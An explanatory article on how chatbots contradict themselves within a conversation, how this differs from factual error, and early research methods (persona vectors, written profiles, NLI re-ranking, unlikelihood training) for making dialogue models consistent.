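# Self-contradiction in chatbot conversations and how it differs from factual error

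## What counts as a contradiction within a conversation

A chatbot contradicts itself when one of its replies cannot be true together with something it said earlier in the same conversation and has not withdrawn. *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one speaker mentions having hurt a toe doing ballet and the other asks, "Do you do ballet practice often?" Several chatbots then wrote the first speaker's next line. One answered, "I don't do ballet myself, I was just watching a performance," and another, "I have never done ballet, but I love the music." A third answered that it does ballet every day, which is consistent with the earlier remark about the toe.

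A reader can see what is wrong with the two denials without knowing anything about ballet, because the fault is a conflict between two lines of the transcript. A factual error is a statement that is false of the world, whatever anyone said before it. A reply can have either fault without the other. Researchers have worked on self-contradiction since the first neural chatbots appeared in 2015.

### How a chatbot arrives at a reply

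The chatbots in the ballet example are response generation models: neural networks that take the conversation so far and produce the next utterance, an utterance being everything one speaker says in one turn. Such a model does not compose a reply as a whole. It assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. If C is the conversation so far and w1 to wm are the words of a reply, the probability of that reply is

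P(w1, …, wm | C) = P(w1 | C) × P(w2 | C, w1) × … × P(wm | C, w1, …, wm−1)

The earlier utterances affect each word's probability only through C. A good model will usually give "never" a low probability after a line about a ballet injury, but no factor in the product measures whether the finished reply is consistent with an earlier line. "No, I've never tried it" is a common answer to questions about hobbies, and that pattern may outweigh the one line that rules it out.

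Chance also plays a part, because most systems draw the next word at random from among the probable ones. Sato and colleagues sampled a hundred candidate replies from each model for each conversation. At every step, the model drew only from the smallest group of top-ranked words whose probabilities add up to at least one half. The researchers wanted to collect contradictions, so they picked candidates that an existing classifier rated as likely contradictions. The ballet denials are therefore fairly probable outputs, but because they were selected this way, they are little evidence of how often these models contradict themselves.

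The example also shows that "the same speaker" means a role in the transcript. The line about the hurt toe came from a corpus of conversations that people had written, and the models took over one side. A model that takes over the injured dancer's role contradicts itself if it denies the injury, even though a person wrote the earlier line.

### Strict and looser definitions

By the strict standard of logic, two sentences contradict each other if there is no possible world in which both are true. *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from much the same idea. Its example is a dialogue agent that says it cannot eat spicy food and later says it eats spicy food every day.

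The strict logical standard misses many contradictions in ordinary text. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, proposed that a contradiction occurs when two sentences are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". They give the pair "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally". Both could be true if there were two boats and two sales, so they are logically consistent, but a reader who met both sentences in descriptions of one event would still take them to conflict.

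The ballet denials fall on either side of this line. "I have never done ballet" cannot be true of someone who hurt a toe doing ballet, but "I don't do ballet myself, I was just watching a performance" could be, since the speaker may have hurt the toe in a single class and watched a performance on another day. Hardly anyone would read it like that, and all three people who judged the reply for Sato and colleagues marked it as contradictory. Work on chatbots needs the looser definition to cover such cases. Under that definition, judges can disagree about what is "extremely unlikely", so Sato and colleagues used three judges and counted a reply as contradictory when at least two did.

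Under either definition, the two sentences must be about the same thing. A sentence giving the diameter of Pluto's moon as about 25 miles doesn't contradict one giving the diameter of Titan as 5,100 kilometres, because they describe different moons. Often the text doesn't make clear whether two phrases refer to the same thing. In those cases, De Marneffe and colleagues assume that they do unless there is clear evidence against it. In their example, one sentence describes a woman who stabbed her partner because she did not want to watch a match, and the other describes "a woman" who passionately wanted to watch the game. They treat the two as the same woman, so they count the sentences as a contradiction.

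### Contradiction as a task for a classifier

To detect contradictions automatically, researchers borrowed natural language inference, a task from language processing. A system receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the premise as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it or being neutral towards it. For example, the premise "I hurt my toe doing ballet" entails "I have done ballet", contradicts "I have never done ballet" and is neutral towards "I practise every day", which could be true or false given the premise.

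It is much harder for a system to tell contradiction from neutrality than to notice that the second text adds something to the first, which is fairly easy. The system has to work out whether the first text rules the addition out. In an example from de Marneffe and colleagues, police defuse some rockets at a plant where about 100 people are working, and then "100 people were injured". The words in the two texts hardly clash, and the reader finds the contradiction only by reasoning that defused rockets cannot go off and so cannot injure anyone. Contradictions are also scarce in ordinary material. De Marneffe and colleagues marked 80 of the 800 pairs in one collection as contradictions, and other researchers had built that collection for testing inference.

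*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) adapted the task to conversation, and later work builds on its formulation. The input is a list of utterances x = {u0, u1, …, un}. The output is a label y, which is 1 if the last utterance un contradicts any earlier utterance and 0 otherwise. Preferably, the system also returns a set I of the positions of the earlier utterances that un contradicts. The ballet exchange has five utterances, and the denial is u4. Its label is y = 1 and I = {0}, because the denial contradicts the opening line about the toe but not the later remark that it hurts pretty badly.

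An example from Nie and colleagues' data has six utterances. A chatbot describes itself as a stay-at-home mom (u3), the human asks how many kids it has (u4), and it answers that it has none yet but plans to marry soon (u5). The label is y = 1, for a contradiction, and the position of the contradicted utterance is I = {3}. Requiring I as well as y tests whether a system can identify the evidence for its label, since a correct label with the wrong positions is probably a guess.

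Natural language inference has three labels, which are entailment, neutrality and contradiction. For this task, Nie and colleagues merged the first two into "non-contradiction" because they were interested only in inconsistency. A reply that repeats an earlier line and a reply unrelated to it therefore both get a 0.

Wen and colleagues use a slightly different setup, in which a system reads a whole dialogue, decides whether it contains a self-contradiction, and then repairs it. If two utterances conflict, the repair may change the earlier one, the later one or both. A contradiction holds between two statements, and the conflict alone does not show which of them is wrong.

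### Self-contradiction and factual error

The local context is everything said so far in the current conversation. Sato and colleagues study only conflicts with this context, not conflicts with facts outside the dialogue. They count the chatbot's persona, a written or learned description of the character it should play, among those outside facts. If the persona includes two dogs and the chatbot claims to have no pets, its reply conflicts with the persona, but it conflicts with the local context only if the dogs have already come up in the conversation.

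A single question is enough to show that contradiction and factual error can each occur without the other. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, then asks again after discussing something else. The capital is Canberra, though many people think it is Sydney.

| First answer | Second answer | Is the second answer true? | Does it contradict the first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | No |
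| Sydney | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Canberra, without acknowledging the change | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney, without acknowledging the change | No | Yes |

A chatbot that is asked twice for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" both times is wrong but consistent, and a user who does not know the answer cannot detect the error from the conversation alone. If the chatbot answers "Sydney" and later "Canberra", it has corrected its error but contradicted itself. Anyone who saw only the second answer would mark it as correct, but the user has seen both and has no indication of which to believe.

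Finding the factual error takes an atlas, while finding the contradiction takes the transcript and the knowledge that Australia has one capital, even if the reader doesn't know which city it is. That background knowledge matters because "Pretoria" followed by "Cape Town" would be less clearly a contradiction about South Africa, which divides the functions of a capital among several cities. De Marneffe and colleagues make a similar observation about a text in which the Channel Tunnel runs from England to France and a sentence in which it connects France and Japan. The two conflict because a tunnel joins only two places, whereas two sentences that name different buyers of food can both be true.

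A chatbot that contradicts itself on a checkable matter has also made a factual error somewhere in the conversation (on the looser definition, it almost certainly has), because two statements that cannot both be true include at least one that is false. The contradiction alone does not show where the error is. In the third row of the table it is in the first answer, in the fourth row it is in the second, and a chatbot that answered "Sydney" and then "Melbourne" would have been wrong both times. A chatbot that never contradicts itself can still make factual errors.

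The title of Nie and colleagues' paper, "I like fish, especially dolphins", contains a factual error but does not contradict itself. It treats dolphins as fish, and Nie and colleagues note in a first-page footnote that dolphins are mammals. In a chat, the line would be part of a self-contradiction only if the same speaker had said something incompatible, for instance that dolphins are mammals and that no mammal is a fish.

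Much of what chatbots say in casual conversation has no fact behind it, since a program has no toe, no children and no taste for spicy food. Invented hobbies and opinions can be judged only against what the same speaker has already said. "I have never done ballet" is literally true of any language model, but it is a contradiction if the chatbot has already claimed to dance ballet. Sato and colleagues open with a speaker who says "I like tennis" and, when asked how often, replies "I hardly ever play. I don't like tennis." The first sentence of the reply is consistent with the original claim, since plenty of people like a sport they rarely play, but the second contradicts it.

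### Commitment and retraction

People often change their minds or correct themselves in conversation without being accused of contradiction. This makes sense if we think of speakers as taking on commitments that they can later withdraw. The philosopher Charles Hamblin formalized this idea in *Fallacies* (1970). According to a McMaster University summary of the book, Hamblin's rule-governed dialogues use "commitment-stores" to track what each speaker is committed to at each turn. An assertion adds an entry to the speaker's store, and the entry stays there until the speaker removes it.

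A speaker's commitment store can come to hold both a statement S and its negation. In one of Hamblin's systems, described in Krabbe's (1999) *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, the other party may then say "Resolve S", and the speaker must give up either S or not-S. In Krabbe's illustration, one person claims never to answer questions, then agrees, when asked, that this was an answer to a question. The person retreats to "Well, sometimes" when faced with the inconsistency.

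The model also accounts for retraction, the open withdrawal of an earlier statement. If a speaker says the capital of Australia is Sydney and later says it is Canberra without withdrawing the first answer, the store contains two incompatible entries. Saying "I was wrong about Sydney, it's Canberra" deletes the first entry and adds the second, so the speaker is never committed to both at once.

Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues (2024), in *Nevermind*, reach the same result by treating retraction as an act aimed at an earlier speech act. Someone who asserts A and later asserts not-A has made two assertions with inconsistent contents, but someone who says "I take A back, it is not the case that A" has not contradicted themselves, because a successful retraction removes the first assertion's effect on the conversation. They illustrate the difference with an example in which Shannon announces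 that Albert will arrive in 15 minutes. An hour later, when someone asks where Albert is, Shannon says he texted that he got held up at work. Shannon no longer stands by the announcement but never told anyone so, and risks no longer being seen as a trustworthy participant.

But retracting a statement doesn't change the fact that the speaker made it. If Shannon had taken back the announcement and then denied ever making it, the denial would be false, and the same is true when a chatbot denies its earlier answer. Retraction also doesn't undo what the listener has done in the meantime. In another of Bussière-Caraes and colleagues' examples, a speaker suggests fish for dinner and later takes the suggestion back, but the fish is already cooking. And a speaker who constantly retracts is of little use even if no two entries in the store ever conflict, because, as Krabbe complains, nobody can build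 an argument on premises that keep disappearing.

A chatbot that reports two conflicting accounts has not contradicted itself, because it has committed itself to neither. De Marneffe and colleagues do count such conflicts as contradictions, which is sensible for someone comparing news reports. In one of their examples, eyewitnesses say that a man jumped over a station turnstile, while leaked documents suggest that he walked in casually.

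### Apparent contradictions

Two statements can look contradictory but need no retraction, because the circumstances or the meaning of the words changed between them. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, describes such changes by comparing a conversation to a baseball game, in which correct play after two strikes differs from correct play after three. Whether a sentence is true or acceptable depends on the "conversational score" when it is spoken: what the parties take for granted, which objects are most prominent, and how precisely they are talking. Lewis's score is broader than Hamblin's store. A later philosophical note, *Scorekeeping* (2018), combines the two approaches and treats an assertion both as a proposal to add information to the common ground and as a commitment by the speaker.

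In the simplest case, the world changes between one statement and the next. Saying "It is morning" in the morning does not contradict saying "It is afternoon" in the afternoon. A person who wants ice cream, eats some and then no longer wants any has nothing to withdraw; Bussière-Caraes and colleagues point out that "I take back what I said earlier" would sound like a joke here. Shannon's case is different because Albert's text message showed that the prediction had been wrong from the start, which calls for a retraction. De Marneffe and colleagues found that many real contradictions between texts arise this way, for example when reports of a death toll change as people learn more about the event.

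What a phrase refers to can also change during a conversation. Lewis describes a monologue in which "the cat" first refers to Bruce, who is dashing about the room, and later to Albert, another cat, who lives in New Zealand. Two sentences about "the cat" may then seem to contradict each other when they concern different animals. Standards of precision can change too, so a pavement that counts as flat may no longer do so once somebody compares it with a desk. Sato and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a reply from the chatbot Plato-2. The speaker had reported a promising interview that day, and the chatbot, replying as the speaker when asked how it went, added that "they called me back to set up an interview". This is consistent if it means a second interview, but not if it means the first, which had already taken place. Sato and colleagues argue that developers should suppress such replies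 even though they have a consistent reading, because some users will interpret them as contradictions.

This sort of charity could go too far. Lewis observes that the conversational score tends to adjust to make whatever someone says acceptable. If it always did, nobody could contradict themselves. But Lewis says this happens only within limits, and for some kinds of change only while nobody objects. No ordinary shift of reference or precision would make it consistent to name both Sydney and Canberra as Australia's capital.

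Changing the topic does not in itself create a contradiction. If a chatbot is asked how often it practises ballet and replies with a question about lunch, the reply is irrelevant but conflicts with nothing. Sato and colleagues expected fewer contradictions after utterances that are not questions because such utterances leave the next speaker free to change the topic. Earlier statements still count after the topic changes, so if ballet comes up again, a reply can still contradict what was said about the hurt toe.

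### The other speaker's statements

Hamblin gives each speaker a separate store, so a chatbot contradicts itself only when its own commitments conflict. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the chatbot answers "Canberra", it has contradicted the user, not itself. If it first agrees with the user and then answers "Canberra", it may contradict itself, because agreeing puts the user's claim into its own store. The kind of agreement also matters, since Krabbe distinguishes an assertion, which the speaker must defend on request, from a concession, which only lets the other side use the claim in an argument. A chatbot that goes along with "suppose Sydney were the capital" has not asserted that it is.

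Sometimes a chatbot contradicts itself by repeating what its partner said as if it applied to itself. In one conversation from Sato and colleagues, one speaker describes taking photographs in the snow over the weekend, and the other replies that it rained all weekend where they live. Plato-2, continuing as the first speaker, wrote "we got to enjoy the cold rain", which matches the partner's weather but contradicts the first speaker's own account. Sato and colleagues suggest that models may fail to distinguish their partner's statements from their own.

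In Nie and colleagues' formal task, y is 1 when the last utterance contradicts any earlier information in the dialogue, whichever speaker supplied it. In practice, they asked people to write conversations in which a speaker contradicts themselves, and one of their detectors compares the last utterance only with the same speaker's earlier ones. Restricting the comparison to one speaker avoids counting ordinary disagreement as contradiction, but it also removes context that a reader needs. If the dancer with the hurt toe had been asked "Have you ever done ballet?" and answered "No", the answer would contradict the opening line only when read together with the other speaker's question.

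## 2015–2020: early neural chatbots and the first attempts to keep them consistent

Before 2015, most conversational programs relied on hand-written rules and handled a narrow task such as booking a flight. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) of Google instead trained a neural network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, only to predict each sentence from the one before it. The network could chat about almost anything. On 200 test questions, human judges preferred its answers 97 times and those of an older chatbot, CleverBot, 60 times.

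Vinyals and Le's chatbot also contradicted itself. When asked "what is your job?", it said it was a lawyer. When asked "what do you do?" immediately afterwards, it said it was a doctor. They had expected this sort of failure when two questions mean the same thing but use different words.

CleverBot did no better on the same two questions, answering that it worked in mental health and then that it had no job. So self-contradiction is older than neural chatbots, but when a chatbot uses hand-written rules, a programmer can at least search for the one at fault. Vinyals and Le trained a second network on chats from a computer helpdesk. After a user said the computer ran Linux, the network wrote "we have linux on your machine" and then, in its next line, asked whether the machine had Windows XP or Windows 7. This contradiction is subtler because the question implies, rather than states, that the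 machine runs Windows.

### Why next-word training allows contradictions

To train a model is to adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. If C is the conversation so far and w1 to wm are the words a person actually replied with, the loss on that example is

L = −[log P(w1 | C) + log P(w2 | C, w1) + … + log P(wm | C, w1, …, wm−1)]

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the person's whole reply, so a higher probability means a smaller loss. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the total loss over millions of examples.

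The training examples come from many speakers with different lives. Film subtitles, for instance, include lawyers, doctors and people without jobs. The total loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer follows each question. Suppose 6% of characters asked "what is your job?" say they are lawyers and 5% say they are doctors, and the figures are reversed for "what do you do?". A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly and always gives the most common answer will say "lawyer" to the first question and "doctor" to the second. It contradicts itself even without random sampling, because the two answers come from different people. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, describe the result of such training as "a model averaged over many different speakers".

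The subtitle model could have avoided calling itself a lawyer and then a doctor if it had learned that people rarely say both in quick succession. It had almost no chance to learn this, because each training example paired a sentence only with the one just before it. Subtitles also don't mark who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated every new sentence as a change of speaker, although one character often speaks several in a row. The model could use a fact stated in the same message as the question. When given "my name is david. what is my name?", it answered "david".

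A longer context would not have solved the problem, because the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the one reply a human actually wrote. In the previous section's example of the dancer with the hurt toe, suppose the human reply to the question about ballet practice was "Twice a week". Two models each give that reply a probability of 0.2, so each has a loss of −log 0.2, or about 1.61. The first model spreads the remaining 0.8 over consistent replies such as "Every Tuesday", while the second puts all of it on "I have never done ballet". If each model draws its reply at random according to these probabilities, the second will contradict the dancer's earlier line four times out of five. The two models still have the same loss on this example, because no term in the formula penalises a conflict with an earlier turn.

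The loss does favour consistency indirectly. People rarely contradict themselves within a conversation, so a model that keeps track of earlier turns will predict their words a little better. But this effect is weak, because only a few words in a typical reply depend on what the speaker said several turns ago, and the loss gives those words no extra weight. Vinyals and Le wrote that predicting the next step does not capture the purpose of human conversation, which is to exchange information over a longer stretch, and they listed the lack of anything to ensure consistency as an obvious limitation. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) makes much the same point, that choosing replies by their likelihood does not guarantee that a system's answers will agree with each other.

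### A vector for each speaker

If the trouble comes from averaging over many speakers, one remedy is to tell the model which speaker to be. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) tried this at Microsoft in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*. They first showed that an ordinary model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation contradicted itself. It said that it lived in Los Angeles, but when asked which city it lived in, it said Madrid. It also said that it was born in Canada and grew up in Texas, which is possible for one person, but nobody would expect one person to live in Los Angeles and Madrid at the same time.

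Their remedy was to give each Twitter user i a vector vi, which is a list of numbers standing for that user. At each step of a reply, the network receives this vector together with the previous word, so the probability of the next word becomes

P(wt | C, w1, …, wt−1, vi)

The vector's numbers start random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network, using the same kind of loss as before. The vector therefore comes to hold whatever helps predict that user's replies, such as dialect, age or country. To have enough text for each person, Li, Galley and colleagues selected 74,003 users who had each taken at least 60 conversational turns in six months of 2012.

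Users who write alike end up with similar vectors, so the model can use what one user has said to fill in what another hasn't. If two users both sound British but only one has said they live in the UK, the model becomes more likely to say that the other does too. In effect, it predicts what people like the speaker would say, rather than what people in general would say, as the ordinary model did.

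The table below compares the ordinary model's answers with those the new model gave for two users. Each row has two questions about the same matter.

| Questions | Ordinary model | With the vector of user 1 | With the vector of user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of residence, then country | Madrid, England | London, England | Jakarta, Indonesia |
| Major, then subject studied in college | Psychology, English literature | Business, business studies | Business, psychology |
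| Age, asked in two ways | 16, 18 | 18, 18 | 18, then a different age |

The model's answers for user 1 are consistent, and it has evidently learned that London is in England. For user 2, it places Jakarta in Indonesia but gives two different ages and two different college subjects.

For a broader test, Li, Galley and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers ought to agree, such as "Are you vegan or vegetarian?" and "Do you eat beef?". They collected answers from the new model and the ordinary one for 20 users per pair, and five judges compared them. Excluding ties, the judges found the new model at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7% of cases. The new model won clearly in 6.1% of comparisons and the ordinary model in 1.6%, so in most cases the judges saw a slight difference or none. Li, Galley and colleagues acknowledged that their gains were "not spectacular". Because the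 judges only said which model was better, the test didn't measure how often either one contradicted itself.

The ordinary model, which had no persona, was a stronger baseline than its contradictory answers about where it lived suggest. Li, Galley and colleagues point out in a footnote that "I'm not pregnant" is an excellent answer for a model that represents people in general, since it is true of most people and conflicts with few other answers. A model that plays a particular person has to give more unusual answers, and each of these limits what it can consistently say later.

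A speaker vector changes the odds of each answer, but it stays the same throughout a conversation and so keeps no record of what the chatbot has said. If a user's tweets never mentioned a college subject, the vector can only make the subjects that similar users studied more likely, and the chatbot can still name different subjects when the question is worded differently. People also cannot read the vector to find out what user 2 studied.

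### Written profiles

Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector with a short text that people can read. They paid crowdworkers to write 1,155 character profiles, each with at least five short sentences. One profile describes an artist who has four children and a new cat, enjoys walking and loves *Game of Thrones*. They then paired workers at random, gave each a profile and asked them to get to know each other while playing their characters. The resulting dataset, Persona-Chat, contains 10,907 conversations with 162,064 utterances.

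With this data, a model can learn how replies depend on a profile. Zhang and colleagues built some models that write new replies word by word, and others, called ranking models, that pick a reply from the human utterances in the training data. Their memory-based models weight each sentence in the profile by its similarity to the current conversation, with the weights adding up to one. If the other person has just asked about pets, the sentence about the cat should influence the reply most.

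The profile made human replies easier to predict. One ranking model, which had to pick the reply a person had really given from 20 candidates, succeeded 35% of the time without a profile and 51% with one. But Zhang and colleagues also had workers reword every profile, for example changing "I like basketball" to "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". With the reworded profiles, the model's success rate fell back to 35%. Much of the gain had apparently come from matching words, which does little to stop a chatbot from changing its answer when a question is reworded.

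The effect on consistency was small. After each conversation, a worker rated the chatbot's consistency from 1 to 5. The instructions gave "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets" as an example of inconsistency. The average was 2.98 for a word-by-word model without a profile and 3.14 for one with a profile. For ranking models the figures were 3.36 and 3.44, and human partners scored 4.36. Zhang and colleagues conclude that annotators find models with profiles more consistent. However, they collected only 100 conversations per model, and the ratings had standard deviations of around 1.3. The standard error of each difference is therefore nearly 0.2, so either gain could be due to chance.

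The training data made a much larger difference. Models trained on Twitter or film subtitles scored only about 2 for consistency, well below even the Persona-Chat models without a profile. The profiles did affect what the chatbots talked about. Workers asked to guess which of two profiles belonged to their partner were right 72% of the time when the partner was the word-by-word model with a profile, and 51% of the time when it was the model without one.

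Sample conversations show what the ratings measured. One chatbot without a profile said that it was allergic to pets, and soon afterwards that it had a cat which had been with it "through three wives". When the worker remarked on this, it replied that it had no animals. A profile did not always prevent such mistakes: a ranking model whose profile listed two cats said in its first reply that it had no pets. Researchers later disagreed about whether a conflict with a profile alone is a self-contradiction or a factual error.

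Even a model that never conflicts with its profile can contradict itself, because a profile of five sentences leaves most questions unanswered. In one conversation between two people, the partner asked the artist how old the four children were, and the artist said they ranged from 10 to 21. The partner, whose profile did not mention children, said "I do not have children at the moment." Both speakers had to invent these details and were then committed to them. If the artist had later described all four children as toddlers, that would have contradicted the earlier answer but not the profile.

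Chatbots invent details in the same way. One model had a profile about Italian food, a big dog, travel and long walks. It mentioned a book on writing, and when its partner asked whether it was a writer, it claimed to be "a great author". That claim appeared only in the conversation, so the profile could not help the model stay consistent with it. A longer profile would delay this problem but could not remove it, since the other person can always ask about something the profile leaves out. The model would need to stay consistent with each new claim it made, and the training loss still did not require that.

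### Labelled contradictions and re-ranking

Another option was to leave the chatbot unchanged and have a second model check its replies. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) treated consistency as a case of natural language inference, which labels pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They defined contradiction loosely enough to include pairs of utterances that the same persona would be unlikely to say, such as claims to be a lawyer and a doctor.

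A classifier for this task needs many labelled pairs, and existing collections did not suit conversation. When Welleck and colleagues took a classifier trained on image captions and tested it on sentences from chats, it was right only about 46% of the time, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label. Paying people to label hundreds of thousands of pairs would have been expensive, so the researchers had them label single sentences and derived the pair labels from those automatically.

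Crowdworkers reduced each of the 10,832 profile sentences in Persona-Chat to a triple that stated its main fact. "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). A program then attached the triples to chat utterances that mentioned the same thing or used very similar words. Two sentences with the same triple formed an entailing pair. To make contradictory pairs, Welleck and colleagues changed one part of a triple and matched sentences that carried the original with sentences that carried the altered version:

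- Changing the relation turns liking an activity into disliking it. This pairs a speaker who doesn't enjoy preparing food with one who likes to cook.
- Changing the value turns short into tall. This pairs "height is missing from my stature" with "i am 7 foot tall".
- Changing a number turns three sisters into four.

Neutral pairs came from unrelated facts, such as owning a car and owning pets, and from small talk. The training set, Dialogue NLI, had 310,110 pairs, about 110,000 of them contradictions.

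The method produces some doubtful labels. More than two thirds of the training contradictions came from changing a value, on the assumption that a person has, for instance, only one profession and one nationality, though many people have two. To check the test set, Welleck and colleagues asked three people to label each of its 16,500 pairs and kept the 12,376 on which at least two agreed with the automatic label. They dropped the other quarter but did not run this check on the training pairs, which came from the same method.

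The best classifier reached 88% accuracy on the full test set and 92% on the checked part. Welleck and colleagues used it for re-ranking, which means generating or collecting several candidate replies and choosing among them with a second model. A ranking chatbot first gives each candidate i a score si, with s1 for the top candidate and sk for the one in place k. The classifier then compares each candidate with every sentence of the profile. If it finds a contradiction, ci is its highest confidence in one; otherwise ci is 0. The new score is

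si′ = si − λ × (s1 − sk) × ci

Welleck and colleagues set λ to 1 and k to 10. If the classifier is certain that the top candidate contradicts the profile, the candidate's score falls from s1 to s1 − (s1 − s10), which is the tenth candidate's score. In their example, the profile included "i love country music", but the chatbot's top candidate said that it did not like country (score 0.261), and its second was "I hate country music" (0.203). Re-ranking moved both down and replaced them with candidates that did not contradict the profile, such as "do you like country music?"

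The researchers built three test sets. For each conversation, the chatbot chose among the real reply, ten replies that agreed with the profile, ten that contradicted it and ten random ones. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the chatbot's first choice contradicted the profile.

| Topic of the test set | Before re-ranking | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Possessions, pets and family | 32.5% | 8.96% |
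| Likes and dislikes | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Personal attributes | 8.0% | 5.7% |

The chatbot also picked the real reply more often, so its replies became more consistent without becoming less relevant. But the test favoured the method, because the candidates and the classifier's training data were labelled using the same sort of triples.

The improvement was smaller in conversations with people. Workers held 100 conversations with each version and marked every reply that contradicted the profile or an earlier utterance. The share of contradictory replies fell from 23% to 19%. Adjusting for how strictly each worker marked replies changed these figures to 25% and 16%, with standard deviations of 8 and 6 percentage points. An improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain.

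The checker compared candidate replies only with the profile. If the profile didn't mention work, a chatbot could claim to be a lawyer and then a doctor without the checker detecting the contradiction. Welleck and colleagues suggested in a footnote that future work could check earlier utterances too. Their chatbot also picked its replies from a fixed set of sentences written by people, whereas most later chatbots write their own.

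Other researchers tried to build what the classifier had learned into models that write replies. *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019) notes that the loss functions of earlier persona models did not account for consistency. According to *Improving Personality Consistency in Conversation by Persona Extending* (2022), Song and colleagues used inference labels as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own output, and in other work gave a model extra training on the inference task itself.

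### Unlikelihood training

Re-ranking leaves the chatbot's probabilities unchanged, so the chatbot is as likely as before to generate a contradictory reply, and the checker has to catch it. Margaret Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) changed the training loss instead, in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. A different Li, Jiwei Li, led the study on speaker vectors.

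They began by measuring the perplexity of contradictions under an ordinary model. The lower a text's perplexity, the more probable the model considers it. For a reply of m words to which the model assigns overall probability P, the perplexity is P to the power −1/m. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words at each step. The ordinary model was trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments and then on Persona-Chat conversations, and by the usual standards it was among the best of its time.

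The model nevertheless rated contradictions as more likely than unrelated replies. Its perplexity was 12.5 for replies that contradicted a given line of conversation and 36.7 for neutral ones. Li, Roller and colleagues think this happened because a contradiction tends to repeat most of the words in the line it contradicts. In one of their examples, a speaker mentions working in real estate for 12 years. The model gave a perplexity of 3.1 to a near copy that said "fifteen years" and 3.9 to a consistent paraphrase. Because the model scores a sentence word by word, one wrong number has little effect on the perplexity when every other word is familiar.

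Their remedy came from earlier work by Welleck and others on stopping language models from repeating themselves. Ordinary training raises the probability of good replies, and unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of bad ones. For a contradictory reply with words y1 to ym, the added loss is

LU = −[log(1 − P(y1 | C)) + log(1 − P(y2 | C, y1)) + … + log(1 − P(ym | C, y1, …, ym−1))]

A word's term is near 0 when the word's probability is near 0, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The full loss is L + α × LU, where L is the ordinary loss on good replies, LU is the penalty, and α sets how much the penalty counts.

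For example, suppose a speaker has just said that they do not like running, and the contradictory reply is "I love running". With invented numbers, training lowers the probability of "love" from 0.2 to 0.01 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, leaves the probabilities of "I" and "running" unchanged.

| Word | Probability before | Penalty before | Probability after | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
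| I | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| love | 0.2 | 0.223 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| running | 0.4 | 0.511 | 0.4 | 0.511 |
| Whole reply | 0.04 | 1.427 | 0.002 | 1.214 |

The reply becomes twenty times less likely, and its perplexity rises from about 2.9 to 7.9. The formula doesn't isolate the word that causes the contradiction, so it lowers the probability of every word in the reply, and the largest penalty falls on the harmless "I". The ordinary loss on good replies has to correct this. "I despise running" is a good reply here, so training on it raises the probability of "I" again, but no good reply in this context does the same for "love". The method therefore needs good and bad replies that resemble each other. Li, Roller and colleagues took both from Dialogue NLI, using its entailing and neutral pairs as good examples and its contradictory pairs as bad ones.

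The researchers compared the perplexity a model gave to two replies, where a lower figure means the model finds the reply more likely. After a line from a speaker who doesn't like running, the ordinary model gave "I love running" 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, so it slightly preferred the contradiction. After unlikelihood training, the figures were 226.9 and 9.4. When the researchers changed the line so that the speaker did like running, the preference reversed, with 3.1 for "I love running" and 247.1 for "I despise running". The trained model was therefore using the earlier line rather than simply avoiding the word "love".

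They also gave the model pairs of ready-made replies, one neutral and one contradictory, and counted how often the neutral one had the lower perplexity. The next table gives the results for two kinds of context, a single line and a whole conversation with a profile.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of contradictory replies, single line | 12.5 | 248.9 |
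| Perplexity of neutral replies, single line | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Neutral reply preferred, single line | 18% | 78% |
| Perplexity of contradictory replies, whole conversation | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Perplexity of neutral replies, whole conversation | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Neutral reply preferred, whole conversation | 36.8% | 69.8% |

Perplexity on ordinary human conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9 at most, so the penalty did little damage to the model's general ability. The penalty was much less effective when the context was a whole conversation, as it is for a chatbot, and the model still ranked the contradiction above the neutral reply in about three cases out of ten.

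Nie and colleagues, including Jason Weston, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, called this a preliminary study that "did not measure actual generations or contradiction rates". The criticism is correct. For contradictions, Li, Roller and colleagues report only perplexities on existing sentences and the choices they derived from those perplexities. They did ask people to judge generated text, but only for repetition and the overuse of common words.

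In conversation, a chatbot writes its own replies rather than choosing between two prepared sentences. A model may learn to give "I love running" a very low probability and still write "I go jogging every morning for fun". The perplexity results show that training can change a model's preferences in the right direction, but they don't measure how often the model contradicts itself in the replies it writes.

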